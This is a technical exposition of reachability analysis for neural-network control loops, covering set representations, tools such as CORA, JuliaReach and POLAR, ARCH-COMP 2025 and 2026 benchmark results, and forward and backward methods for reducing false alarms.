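Star sets generalise zonotopes by allowing any linear inequalities on the weights, so they can represent any bounded polyhedron. A tool can treat an unstable ReLU exactly by splitting a star set into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z ≤ 0, but this can double the number of sets at every unstable neuron. The tool can avoid this by keeping one set and adding a variable y for the output, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line described earlier. These constraints form a triangle around the ReLU's graph, which is tighter than the zonotope's parallelogram. Zhang and Xu similarly limit the size of their hybrid zonotopes by replacing the exact graph of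 some ReLUs with a relaxed set that needs no two-valued weights.

Curved approximations can follow the network more closely. A *Taylor model* consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder. It encloses a function f over a domain D if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. To add two Taylor models, a tool adds their polynomials and their remainders. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials, drops the terms above a chosen degree, and enlarges the remainder to cover the dropped terms and the products that involve the old remainders. The polynomial need not come from a Taylor series, so Taylor models can also enclose ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

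Finally, a mixed-integer linear program can represent a ReLU network without any relaxation. Chen (2022), in *Functional Overapproximation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, gives the usual encoding of y = ReLU(z), with a variable v that must be 0 or 1 and a sufficiently large constant M:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + M·v, y ≤ M·(1 − v).

If v = 0, the first and third conditions force y = z, and the second then allows this only for z ≥ 0. If v = 1, the second and fourth force y = 0, and the first then allows this only for z ≤ 0. Once every neuron is encoded, a solver can find the network's smallest and largest output over the current set, though it may have to try very many combinations of active and inactive neurons. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) uses the range-analysis tool Sherlock,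 which reduces this work by searching locally with gradients. Sherlock calls the solver only when this search gets stuck, and then only to find a slightly better solution.

### Advancing the plant

If the plant is linear and runs in discrete time, it maps a zonotope of states and control inputs exactly to another zonotope. Most benchmarks have nonlinear differential equations, which rarely have closed-form solutions. Tools enclose the solutions in a *flowpipe*, a sequence of sets, each containing all trajectories during one short time interval.

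When the sets are Taylor models, the flowpipe gives the state as a polynomial in the time and the initial state. Consider the equation dx/dt = −x with an initial state x₀ between 1 and 2. For times t between 0 and 0.1, the solution lies in

x₀·(1 − t + t²/2) + [−0.0004, 0].

For each x₀, this formula gives a band less than a thousandth wide, whereas an interval would only place the state between about 0.9 and 2. Here the exact solution, x₀·e⁻ᵗ, shows that the remainder is large enough. Without an exact solution, a tool builds the polynomial by repeatedly inserting an approximation into the differential equation and integrating. It then chooses a candidate remainder, inserts the whole enclosure (polynomial plus remainder) into the equation, and integrates again. If the result lies inside the original enclosure, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too.

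Jafarpour and colleagues use a box to advance the plant with less computation. They build an *embedding system* with twice as many state variables, one copy for the lower ends of the box and one for the upper ends. The equation for each end bounds how fast trajectories on that side of the box can move outward. One ordinary simulation of the embedding system therefore gives a box around all trajectories of the original system at every time, but boxes cannot express relations between the state variables.

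For discrete-time plants, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, instead bring the plant into the same form as a ReLU network. They first break its formula into elementary operations. The expression sin(x² + y − log z), for example, becomes

v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃.

The third equation is linear and needs no change. OVERT replaces each of the others with two inequalities that bound the curve below and above by piecewise-linear functions. A product of two variables is not a function of one variable, so OVERT first shifts the variables to make them positive and then writes x·y as exp(log x + log y). The plant and the ReLU network then consist entirely of piecewise-linear relations, so one mixed-integer program can represent both. Minimising and maximising each state variable gives a box that contains the next reachable set.

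Every trajectory of the original system satisfies these inequalities, so proving that none of their solutions is unsafe also proves the original system safe. Sidrane and colleagues contrast this with replacing the plant by a model fitted to data. Such a model can overestimate or underestimate the plant's dynamics, so proving the model safe does not prove the original plant safe.

The later combinatorial methods bound functions of several variables directly. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues build enclosures from a grid of points, each with a lower and an upper value. They divide the space between the points into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and interpolate the values linearly on each one. FABRIC, also by Akinwande and colleagues, combines enclosures of this type with the exact encoding of the network.

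### Keeping state and control together

Good bounds on the network and on the plant can still produce a poor overapproximation of the loop. In the running example without disturbance, the state starts between 1 and 2, and the network's output, −0.5x, lies between −1 and −0.5. Both intervals are exact. If a tool computes the next state x + u from the two intervals alone, it gets [1, 2] + [−1, −0.5] = [0, 1.5], while the exact set is [0.5, 1].

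The lower end, 0, would require x = 1 and u = −1, but the network outputs −1 only when x = 2. The upper end, 1.5, would require x = 2 and u = −0.5, which is the output for x = 1. The interval calculation includes these impossible combinations because it does not track which state produces which control input.

In the second step, the tool starts from [0, 1.5], for which the network's output lies between −0.75 and 0. Adding the intervals gives [−0.75, 1.5], while the exact set is [0.25, 0.5]. The width of the computed set has grown from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25 and will keep growing by half at every step, although the real system halves the width each time. The controller is meant to counteract the deviation, but the calculation loses this effect because it lets x and u vary independently.

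Bounding u as a function of x helps, but a tighter range for u would not, since the range in the first step was already exact. For x between 1 and 2, neither neuron is unstable, so linear relaxation gives exactly u = −0.5x. Substituting this into the plant gives x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and the tool obtains the exact set [0.5, 1]. The same substitution in the next step gives [0.25, 0.5].

Dutta and colleagues found the same problem in a benchmark called TORA, in which a motor turns a weight inside a cart to damp the cart's motion on a spring. The plant has four state variables, and the controller has three hidden layers with 300 neurons in total and acts once per time unit. The initial set is only 0.01 wide in each variable. Dutta and colleagues first combined two established tools, using Sherlock to compute the range of the control input and the flowpipe tool to advance the plant under that range.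 After two control steps, the sets were too large for the calculation to continue. When they replaced the range with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, the calculation covered all 20 control steps and agreed closely with simulations.

Chen emphasises that Sherlock computed the exact range of the control input in every step and that the flowpipe tool handled the differential equations well. Without disturbances, the initial state determines every later state and control input. The chained calculation discarded this dependence each time it passed a plain range from one tool to the other. Chaining the tools gave very inaccurate results on every benchmark in the evaluation by Dutta and colleagues, not only TORA.

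### The wrapping effect

Errors also accumulate when a tool encloses each new set in a simple shape. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates the plane by 45 degrees in every step, and the tool stores each set as a box with horizontal and vertical sides. The initial set is a square. After one step, the true set is a square resting on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. The tool then rotates this whole box, including the added corners, and encloses the result in another upright box. After eight steps, the true set has returned to its starting position, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area.

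This is the *wrapping effect*. It occurs even though every box is the smallest one around the set it encloses, because each step treats the unreachable states added by earlier steps as reachable. The loss of the link between state and control can be seen as the same effect. In the running example, the pairs (x, u) that can occur form a line segment from (1, −0.5) to (2, −1). Using separate intervals for x and u replaces this segment with the smallest axis-aligned rectangle around it, and two of the rectangle's corners are the impossible pairs that produce 0 and 1.5.

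A more flexible shape reduces wrapping. A zonotope can represent a rotated square exactly, so it would produce no error in the example. But disturbances and unstable neurons add new vectors at every step, and to limit their number, a tool must eventually merge some of them, which introduces wrapping again. Taylor models can represent curved sets, and their polynomials keep track of relations between variables. However, their remainders are boxes, so wrapping can still occur. If the remainders grow large enough, a Taylor-model calculation is no better than interval arithmetic.

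### What successive tools carried from step to step

The tools have developed largely by preserving more of these relations. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), the developers of NNV (Neural Network Verification) explain that it computes star sets for the network and uses the zonotope-based tool CORA for nonlinear plants. It therefore carries a set of states from one control step to the next. According to Schilling and colleagues, converting between the two representations loses dependencies. Exact star sets for the network do not prevent this loss, for the same reason that Sherlock's exact ranges did not.

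Verisig, which appeared in 2019, removes the conversion by turning the network into part of the plant. This works because sigmoid and tanh are solutions of simple differential equations. For a fixed neuron input z, the function g(t) = sigmoid(t·z) starts at g(0) = 0.5, satisfies dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), and equals sigmoid(z) at t = 1. An ODE tool can therefore evaluate a neuron by integrating this equation over one unit of artificial time. The network becomes a sequence of such equations, and a single Taylor-model calculation runs through network and plant, preserving their dependencies. Huang and colleagues note in *ReachNN* that the converted system can become prohibitively large and that the method does not work for ReLU, which has no suitable differential equation.

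Dutta and colleagues' polynomial method, which later papers call Sherlock after the range tool inside it, works for ReLU networks. In each control step, it samples states from the current set, runs the network on them and fits a polynomial to the results. The difficult part is bounding the polynomial's error at the states it did not sample. Comparing the polynomial directly with the network would mean solving a nonlinear optimisation problem with integer variables, which is too large for existing solvers even when the network is tiny. Dutta and colleagues therefore compare each of them with a piecewise-linear function. Interval analysis bounds the function's distance from the polynomial, and a mixed-integer linear program bounds its distance from the network. Adding the two bounds gives a sound error interval.

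The polynomial and its error interval form a Taylor model of the network over the current set. The current set is also represented as a Taylor model in the initial state, so substituting it into the network's model gives the control input as a polynomial in the initial state plus an error interval. The method therefore carries forward, at each step, an approximate formula for the current state in terms of the initial state.

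ReachNN keeps this scheme but obtains the polynomial in a different way, which also covers sigmoid, tanh and networks with mixed activations. It uses Bernstein polynomials. For a function f of one variable between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d)·C(d, k)·xᵏ·(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. Computing it requires only the network's outputs at d + 1 evenly spaced points. To bound the error, ReachNN evaluates it on a grid of samples and adds an allowance for how much it can change between them. The allowance comes from a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how steeply the network's output can change with its input.

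The number of coefficients and samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Chen lists six benchmark problems with ReLU controllers on which both ReachNN and Sherlock succeeded, and ReachNN took between 7 and about 460 times as long. With sigmoid controllers, ReachNN proved that the system reaches its goal in the first two problems, while Verisig gave no answer. In the next two, also with sigmoid controllers, both ReachNN and Verisig succeeded, and Verisig was much faster.

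*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) represents the current set as a Taylor model in the initial state and sends it through the network layer by layer, instead of approximating the network as a whole. Each activation has one input, so it needs only a one-variable polynomial. POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial where an activation has no derivative. Elsewhere it computes both a Bernstein and a Taylor approximation and keeps the more accurate one. All the resulting polynomials have the initial state as their variable, so their size does not depend on the size of the network. Huang and colleagues prove that the final formula encloses the state reached from each initial state, which is stronger than enclosing the reachable set as a whole.

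POLAR also reduces the wrapping of remainders. When a remainder box J passes through two weight matrices W₁ and W₂, a simple method encloses W₁J in a box, multiplies that box by W₂ and encloses the result again. POLAR keeps the matrices as symbols and applies their product W₂W₁ to J. If W₁ were a rotation and W₂ its inverse, the product would leave J unchanged, whereas the simple method would enlarge it twice. In three case studies presented by Chen, a co-author of POLAR, POLAR was 7 to 11 times as fast as Verisig 2.0, a successor of Verisig that also passes Taylor models through the layers.

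The method of Schilling and colleagues keeps separate tools for the two parts, with Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and improves the conversion between them. Consider one component of a Taylor model:

0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

The linear terms already have the form of a zonotope, so only the nonlinear part and the remainder lose their dependencies. The curved term 0.6x₁² lies between 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 plus or minus 0.3, so the conversion moves the centre from 1.7 to 2 and adds a vector of length 0.3. In the other direction, an arbitrary zonotope generally has no exact equivalent as a Taylor model. Schilling and colleagues therefore use *structured* zonotopes, which consist of one vector per dimension plus a box. The conversion is exact because the vectors become the linear part of a polynomial and the box becomes its remainder.

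The method also avoids converting the state back after the network has run. It keeps the state's Taylor model from the plant calculation and changes only the part for the control inputs, so each control step preserves the relations between state variables that the plant calculation established. The method treats the two tools almost as black boxes, and it was the first to analyse every problem from an earlier round of the annual competition.

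### Tools in current use

Development has since moved on. The developers of the four tools in the 2026 competition describe them in its report, which appeared in July 2026:

| Tool | Bounds on the network | Treatment of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, whose weights may multiply one another and so describe curved sets | Set-based methods for linear and nonlinear plants |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear relaxation with CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor-model flowpipes, which it combines symbolically with the linear bounds |
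| immrax | Linear relaxation with CROWN | Embedding systems for boxes and for more general polytopes |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor-model flowpipes |

JuliaReach uses the method of Schilling and colleagues. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach's developers reworked the Taylor-model libraries for the 2026 round, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. immrax analyses a slightly different control loop from the other tools, because it assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of holding its output between control steps. *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation* (2026) lists the same four tools for this category.

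NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026, though this does not show that its developers have abandoned it. Sasaki and colleagues mention Verisig and ReachNN only as participants in earlier rounds. Sherlock and POLAR did not take part in 2026 either, but Flow*, the flowpipe tool that Sherlock relied on, now handles the plant in CROWN-Reach.

Researchers are still working on ways to analyze plant and network in a single calculation. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues observe that tools such as CORA and POLAR can analyze the two together because they express the network in control-theoretic terms, but this limits them to the methods of control theory. CROWN-Reach and immrax can use fast network verifiers but have to connect two kinds of bounds. Mixed-integer methods treat both parts together but do not scale to large networks. The paper's own algorithm, CLIPPER, uses linear relaxation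 for both plant and network, so the bounds on later states remain functions of the initial state and the disturbances.

### Why safety proofs rely on these sets

A safety proof must cover every trajectory, so it uses an overapproximation, a set that contains every reachable state. Overapproximations are also easy to combine. Let F(X, U) be the set of states to which the plant can move from X under control inputs in U. If X′ contains X and U′ contains U, then F(X′, U′) contains F(X, U). Enlarging any set in the calculation can therefore never shrink the final result, so a sound bound on the network and a sound bound on the plant together give a sound bound on the loop. Each bound can be computed without knowing how the other was computed. Separately computed underapproximations do not combine in this way, because a state from one and a control input from the other may never occur together.

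A computed set contains every reachable state if each step of the computation overapproximates the exact result. Researchers could therefore quickly apply verifiers developed for networks in isolation to control systems. The framework of Jafarpour and colleagues accepts any verifier that gives sound bounds on the network, and a better verifier improves the result without requiring a new proof for the loop. A tool can also simplify a set that becomes too complicated, by merging the vectors of a zonotope, lowering the degree of a polynomial or rounding a decimal outward, as long as the new set contains the old one.

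The tool treats unknown quantities the same way as approximation errors, such as the gap between a ReLU and its upper line. If a gust can change the next state by any amount in W, the tool adds W to the set it has computed. If the true plant differs from the formula by at most 0.01 in each variable, the tool adds a box that extends 0.01 in each direction. To account for sensor error, the tool bounds the network's output over a wider set of readings. The proof is valid only if the stated bounds on the disturbance and the model error are correct.

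An imprecise overapproximation can prevent a safety proof but cannot produce a false one. Unlike exact analysis, overapproximation therefore lets an engineer begin with interval bounds, which are fast to compute, and turn to slower methods only if the resulting sets intersect the unsafe set.

Overapproximations can also confirm some violations. For most benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. The set computed for a single run is usually very small. If the whole set lies inside the unsafe region at some time, the true trajectory must be unsafe at that time.

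## False alarms and how they are reduced

If an overapproximation overlaps the unsafe set, the system may or may not be safe. The alarm is false if the overlap contains only states the system cannot reach. In the annual competition, developers mark these inconclusive results "unknown".

Sometimes a second tool can show that an alarm is false. In the 2026 round, JuliaReach could not prove that a quadrotor reaches and holds its required altitude, but CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for the same model. CORA failed on a double pendulum for which JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach found proofs. Both failures came from imprecise computation, not from the controller. Proving that an alarm is real requires an underapproximation or a verified counterexample.

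### Horizon, width and dimension

A simple model shows how errors build up. Let dₖ be the width of the computed set after k steps, and suppose that each step multiplies the width by a factor c and adds a fixed error e. Then, for c other than 1,

dₖ = cᵏ·d₀ + e·(cᵏ − 1)/(c − 1).

With c = 1.1, e = 0.01 and an initial width of 0.1, the computed set is about 0.4 wide after 10 steps and 23 wide after 50. Because c describes the computed sets, it can exceed 1 even if the real system contracts. In the previous section's interval calculation, c was 1.5, although the real loop halves the width at every step.

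Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a continuous-time bound on the width of the boxes that a tool computes. The width can grow exponentially with time, and how much it grows depends on the fastest rate at which the closed loop expands in the region concerned, the initial width, and the error in the bounds on the network.

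A wider initial set also increases the errors themselves, because it makes more ReLUs unstable and loosens their bounds. The effect is stronger with curved functions. If a function's second derivative is at most M in absolute value, a straight line through its values at the ends of an interval of width d can differ from it by up to M·d²/8, so doubling the width can quadruple the error.

With more state variables, an overapproximation can contain more unreachable states. Suppose the exact set is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and a tool encloses it in the smallest box aligned with the axes. If the unsafe set depends on a single variable, the box causes no false alarms, because it has the same extent as the ball along each axis. If the unsafe set depends on the sum of all the variables, the box can cause a false alarm, because the largest sum is n in the box but only √n in the ball. For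 12 variables, the largest sum is 12 in the box and about 3.5 in the ball.

### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Both rounds used the same 12 benchmarks and the same type of server. The table combines the 2026 results from Sasaki and colleagues with the 2025 results for NNV from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. A number is the time in seconds the tool took to prove the property. "Violated" means the tool found a failure, and a dash means its developers list no result.

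| Benchmark and requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 26.8 |
| TORA, ReLU controller: stay within limits for 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| TORA, tanh controller: reach a goal within 5 s | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 63.5 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller: reach the same goal | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 118.3 |
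| Unicycle: reach a goal within 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 | unknown |
| Single pendulum: keep the angle in range from 0.5 to 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | violated | 4.1 | 99.5 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller: stay within limits for 1 s | unknown | 67.3 | – | 824.7 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller: stay within tighter limits for 0.4 s | violated | violated | – | violated | unknown |
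| Airplane: stay within limits for 2 s | violated | violated | – | violated | violated |
| Attitude control: avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | conflicting | 7.2 | unknown |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold an altitude within 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | unknown | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | – | – | unknown | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller: pass an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | unknown | unknown |
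| Navigation, controller trained on sets of states: same task | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 | 405.3 |
| CartPole: balance a pole almost perfectly from 8 to 10 s | 227.2, for a smaller initial set | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The twelfth benchmark, VerticalCAS, concerns an aircraft whose networks advise the pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools analysed simpler versions in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the other aircraft. With the middle acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the less favourable acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV proved safety for only one. These proofs do not cover all the pilot's choices,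 since the acceleration that looks worst in one second may not be the worst over the whole encounter.

The immrax results are not directly comparable because immrax assumes continuous feedback. Under this assumption, a simulated run of the single pendulum enters the permitted range too late, so immrax's verdict differs because its model differs. For attitude control, the table of immrax results shows a violation in both years, but the accompanying text claims a proof.

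The run times also depend on programming languages and on settings that developers chose separately for each benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the competition is not meant to rank the tools.

No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which the spacecraft's speed may not exceed 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition, the only one of its kind in the competition. The margin is also thin at the start. When the spacecraft begins at its closest and fastest, its speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an error of 0.01 is enough to cause a false alarm. JuliaReach succeeded after its developers halved the range of initial velocities, which lowered the highest initial speed to 0.198.

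CartPole is hard to verify because the network acts every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 control steps in ten seconds. The cruise control benchmark has only 50. Each step can add to the error, and at the end the position, angle and angular velocity must be within 0.001 of zero. CORA's proof covers an initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each of the four state variables, which is less than 3% of the original volume.

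The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and verifiers can handle some much larger networks in isolation. The difficulty comes mainly from repeated passes through the control loop. Progress on the open cases has been slow. The 2025 round added only one proof to those of 2024, on the same benchmarks, and the 2026 verdicts were essentially unchanged. JuliaReach, at least, has become faster. Its proof for the double pendulum took 40 minutes in 2025 and 14 in 2026.

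### Splitting the initial set

The most common remedy is to divide the initial set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Every trajectory starts in one of the pieces, so the union of the resulting overapproximations contains the whole reachable set.

In the running example without disturbance, interval propagation turns the initial set [1, 2] into [0, 1.5] after one step. Propagating each half of the initial set separately gives two intervals whose union is [0.25, 1.25], which is closer to the exact set [0.5, 1]. For the half [1, 1.5], the network's output lies between −0.75 and −0.5, so the next state lies in [0.25, 1]. For the half [1.5, 2], the output lies between −1 and −0.75, so the next state lies in [0.5, 1.25]. If the unsafe states begin at 1.3, propagating the whole set raises a false alarm, while propagating the halves separately proves that this step is safe.

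Doubling the number of pieces again would halve the remaining excess at each end. But the interval calculation makes every piece 50% wider in each step, so each doubling delays the growth by fewer than two steps. Splitting therefore works best together with a method that tracks how the control depends on the state.

Cutting the range of each of n state variables into m parts gives mⁿ pieces, so two parts per variable make 4 pieces in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. A tool can limit this number by leaving some variables whole and by further splitting only the pieces that still cause an alarm. The pieces can be analyzed separately, so many processors can share the work.

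The quadrotor benchmark shows how much computation splitting can require. Six of its twelve state variables start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six start at zero. JuliaReach could prove the property only for an initial set one hundredth as wide in each of the first six variables, which took 9.5 seconds. Covering the original set would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes of this size, and about 300,000 years on a single processor at the same speed. CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 larger pieces but still took almost an hour. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes, so a better set representation can be much faster than finer splitting.

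Other benchmarks show similar differences between tools. For the single pendulum, NNV divided the initial set into 1,400 pieces and JuliaReach into 12. For the TORA benchmark with the ReLU controller, JuliaReach needed 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach 12.

The controller's training also affects how much splitting and time verification takes. In the navigation benchmark, one network was trained on individual states and the other on sets of states. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the first network and 25 for the second. CORA had to split recursively for the first and took nearly seven minutes, compared with about two seconds for the second.

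ReachMM-CG, the adaptive method of Harapanahalli and colleagues, determines where and when to split during the computation. At the start of each control interval, it follows a box for a fraction of the interval and uses the rate of widening to estimate the box's width at the end. For example, if growth is exponential and a box widens by 5% in the first tenth of the interval, it will be about 63% wider at the end. If the estimate exceeds a limit set by the user, the algorithm goes back to the start of the interval and divides the box. This concentrates the computation on the regions and times in which the sets grow fastest.

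ReachMM-CG also calls the network verifier less often. Linear bounds that hold on a large box hold on every part of it, and evaluating them on a smaller part gives a narrower range of control inputs. ReachMM-CG can therefore split a box without analysing the network again, and the user decides at how many levels of splitting it computes new network bounds. On one benchmark, Harapanahalli and colleagues report a 33% gain in accuracy in a quarter of the time that the best earlier splitting methods took. ReachMM-CG works with nonlinear plants, disturbances and general activation functions.

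### Encoding several time steps together

Splitting reduces the errors of each step. Another remedy is to enclose the set only after several steps. The tool writes the relations for those steps into one optimisation problem and solves for the largest and smallest values of each variable at the end.

For a linear plant without disturbance, and with linear bounds on the network, the tool maximises or minimises one component of xₖ subject to

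x₀ in the initial set,

xᵢ₊₁ = A·xᵢ + B·uᵢ + c,

lowerᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ uᵢ ≤ upperᵢ(xᵢ), for i = 0, …, k − 1.

Here lowerᵢ and upperᵢ are the bounds on the network at step i. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and constraints, which solvers handle efficiently. Any solution must be one connected sequence of states and control inputs, so it cannot include a state that appears only because an earlier box was too large, unless the bounds on the network allow it.

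In the previous section, repeatedly boxing the rotating square made the result 16 times too wide. A single linear program for all eight rotations gives a box of the original width, because the rotations together return the square to its starting position.

The tool usually still needs boxes for the intermediate steps, because it can bound the network only over a known region. But it uses them only to find the bounds and no longer as the starting sets for the following steps. A box that is too large makes the bounds less accurate, but the remaining constraints still link each state to the ones before it.

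Encoding several steps together makes the optimisation problem larger. With linear relaxations, the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the amount of computation remains moderate. With an exact ReLU encoding, the 0-or-1 variables of all the steps add up, so twenty unstable neurons per step give 200 of them over ten steps. OVERT can also link its piecewise-linear relations for plant and network across steps, and its problem then grows in the same way. A compromise is to encode a few steps at a time and compute an enclosing set after each group.

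### Working backward from the unsafe set

A tool can work backward from the unsafe set instead of forward from the initial set. It overapproximates the unsafe set's may-sets, which contain the states from which some disturbance leads to the unsafe set, and checks that these overapproximations don't intersect the initial set.

For many systems without networks, analysts can follow the dynamics backward almost as easily as forward. With a network, they would have to find the states that produce a given control input, but a network generally has no inverse. ReLU gives zero for every negative input, so infinitely many inputs could have produced an output of zero. A layer's weight matrix may also map different inputs to the same output, and must do so when the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. Linear relaxation does not immediately help, because it requires a region of states over which to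 relax the network, and this region is what the backward computation is supposed to find.

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, solve this problem with a first estimate that ignores the network. Their method, BReach-LP, works with a linear discrete-time plant without disturbance, xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + B·uₖ + c, and known limits on the control input. For each step backward, it does the following:

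1. It finds a box that contains every state from which any permitted control input leads to the target. This takes two linear programs per state variable, one for its smallest value and one for its largest.
2. It uses CROWN to compute linear lower and upper bounds on the network over this box.
3. It solves the linear programs again, but now the control input must lie between the two bounds on the network.

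The result is a smaller box, which becomes the target for the next step backward. It contains every state from which the network's control input leads to the target, because such a state and its input satisfy all the constraints. The calculation uses the network only in the forward direction. Since the model has no disturbance, the exact may-set and must-set are the same. The box is an overapproximation because it includes states from which only some of the control inputs between the bounds lead to the target.

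The user can get better bounds on the network by dividing the first box into cells. The number of linear programs in each round is proportional to the number of state variables times the number of cells. As with the initial set, the number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension.

Errors also accumulate in the backward direction, because each box becomes the target for the next. A second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, therefore encodes several steps together. It first runs BReach-LP, then computes new bounds on the network over the resulting smaller boxes. It then solves the linear programs again, requiring the state to pass through all the later boxes and then reach the original target.

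Rober and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a system with two state variables, position and velocity, and a network with two layers of five ReLU neurons. They estimated the true set by simulation and found the smallest rectangle around it. They defined the error as the computed set's area in excess of the rectangle's, divided by the rectangle's area. At the last step backward, ReBReach-LP reduced the error by 88%, from 21.96 with BReach-LP to 2.74. The run time rose by a factor of 2.5, from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds. The ReBReach-LP set still had almost four times the area of the rectangle.

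The advantage over forward analysis appears when trajectories can pass an obstacle on either side. In another experiment, a network sets both velocity components of a ground robot moving in the plane. The obstacle is a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. Rober and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 examples to steer above or below the obstacle, depending on the robot's position.

If all the initial positions lie above the horizontal axis, the robot always passes above the obstacle, and forward analysis proves safety. If the initial set straddles the axis, some trajectories pass above the obstacle and others below it. A forward tool that uses one convex set per step, such as a box, must include everything between the two groups, including the obstacle. It therefore raises a false alarm, although no trajectory hits the obstacle.

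Dividing the initial set into a 4-by-4 grid did not prevent the false alarm. If all trajectories avoid the obstacle over a fixed horizon, sufficiently small pieces would eventually give a proof, because a ReLU network is continuous and trajectories that start close enough together stay close for a given number of steps. Rober and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that splitting works only if a cut falls exactly on the line where the network changes direction. However, the pieces near that line might have to be extremely small, and the tool is not given the line's location in advance.

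BReach-LP avoids the problem by working backward from the obstacle. Its sets for nine steps backward do not touch the initial set, which proves that the robot is safe over this horizon. The backward calculation took 2.35 seconds, while the inconclusive forward calculation took 0.5 seconds. The analysis can stop early if the computed may-set becomes empty at some step, because no state can then lead to the obstacle in that number of steps or more.

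Rober and colleagues also trained a deliberately faulty network that steers some states towards the obstacle. The backward sets for five and six steps then overlapped the initial set, so ReBReach-LP correctly did not certify the system as safe. The overlap alone did not prove a collision, but simulated trajectories reached the obstacle after six steps.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) also extends the backward approach to nonlinear plants. Its algorithm, BReach-MILP, uses OVERT's piecewise-linear bounds for the plant and a mixed-integer linear program for the network. The network must have piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, whereas the methods for linear plants also accept sigmoid and tanh. The user must specify a region that contains all possible earlier states. Without it, the may-set could include states very far from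 the target whose unrealistically high speeds would let the system reach it. If the region omits a state that can occur, the safety proof does not cover that state.

The first estimate is often much too large because it ignores the network. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) relaxes the network again over the computed may-set, which is a smaller region, and then recomputes the may-set. Repeating this is sound because every version contains the exact may-set, so the bounds on the network remain valid throughout the exact set. DRIP also describes the sets by general linear inequalities instead of boxes. Like BReach-LP, it assumes a linear discrete-time plant.

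Hybrid zonotopes can avoid the relaxation. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) represent the graph of a ReLU network, the set of all pairs (x, N(x)), as one hybrid zonotope. They then select the pairs that the plant maps into the target and keep their states. For a linear discrete-time plant, this gives the exact backward reachable set. Checking whether that set intersects the initial set requires a mixed-integer linear program, which can become very hard to solve as the network or the horizon grows. Exact sets are also possible in Zhang and Xu's later work on recurrent networks, because the plant model is itself a ReLU network. Other nonlinear plants generally require an overapproximation of the plant's graph, which can reintroduce false alarms. Akinwande and colleagues also refine the backward sets that FABRIC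 combines with forward analysis.

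## Computing states that are certainly reached

Going round the control loop as before, but with sets that are too small instead of too large, is not enough to compute an underapproximation. In the running example without disturbance, adding the exact ranges of the state and the control input gave [0, 1.5], while the exact reachable set is [0.5, 1]. The interval [0, 1.5] is a valid but imprecise overapproximation, and it is not an underapproximation because the system cannot reach the states below 0.5 or above 1.

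Shrinking the two ranges before adding them does not help. Every state in [1, 1.1] is a possible initial state, and the network produces every control input in [−1, −0.9]. The sum of these intervals is [0, 0.2], but the system reaches none of the states in it, because the network outputs values near −1 only when the state is near 2.

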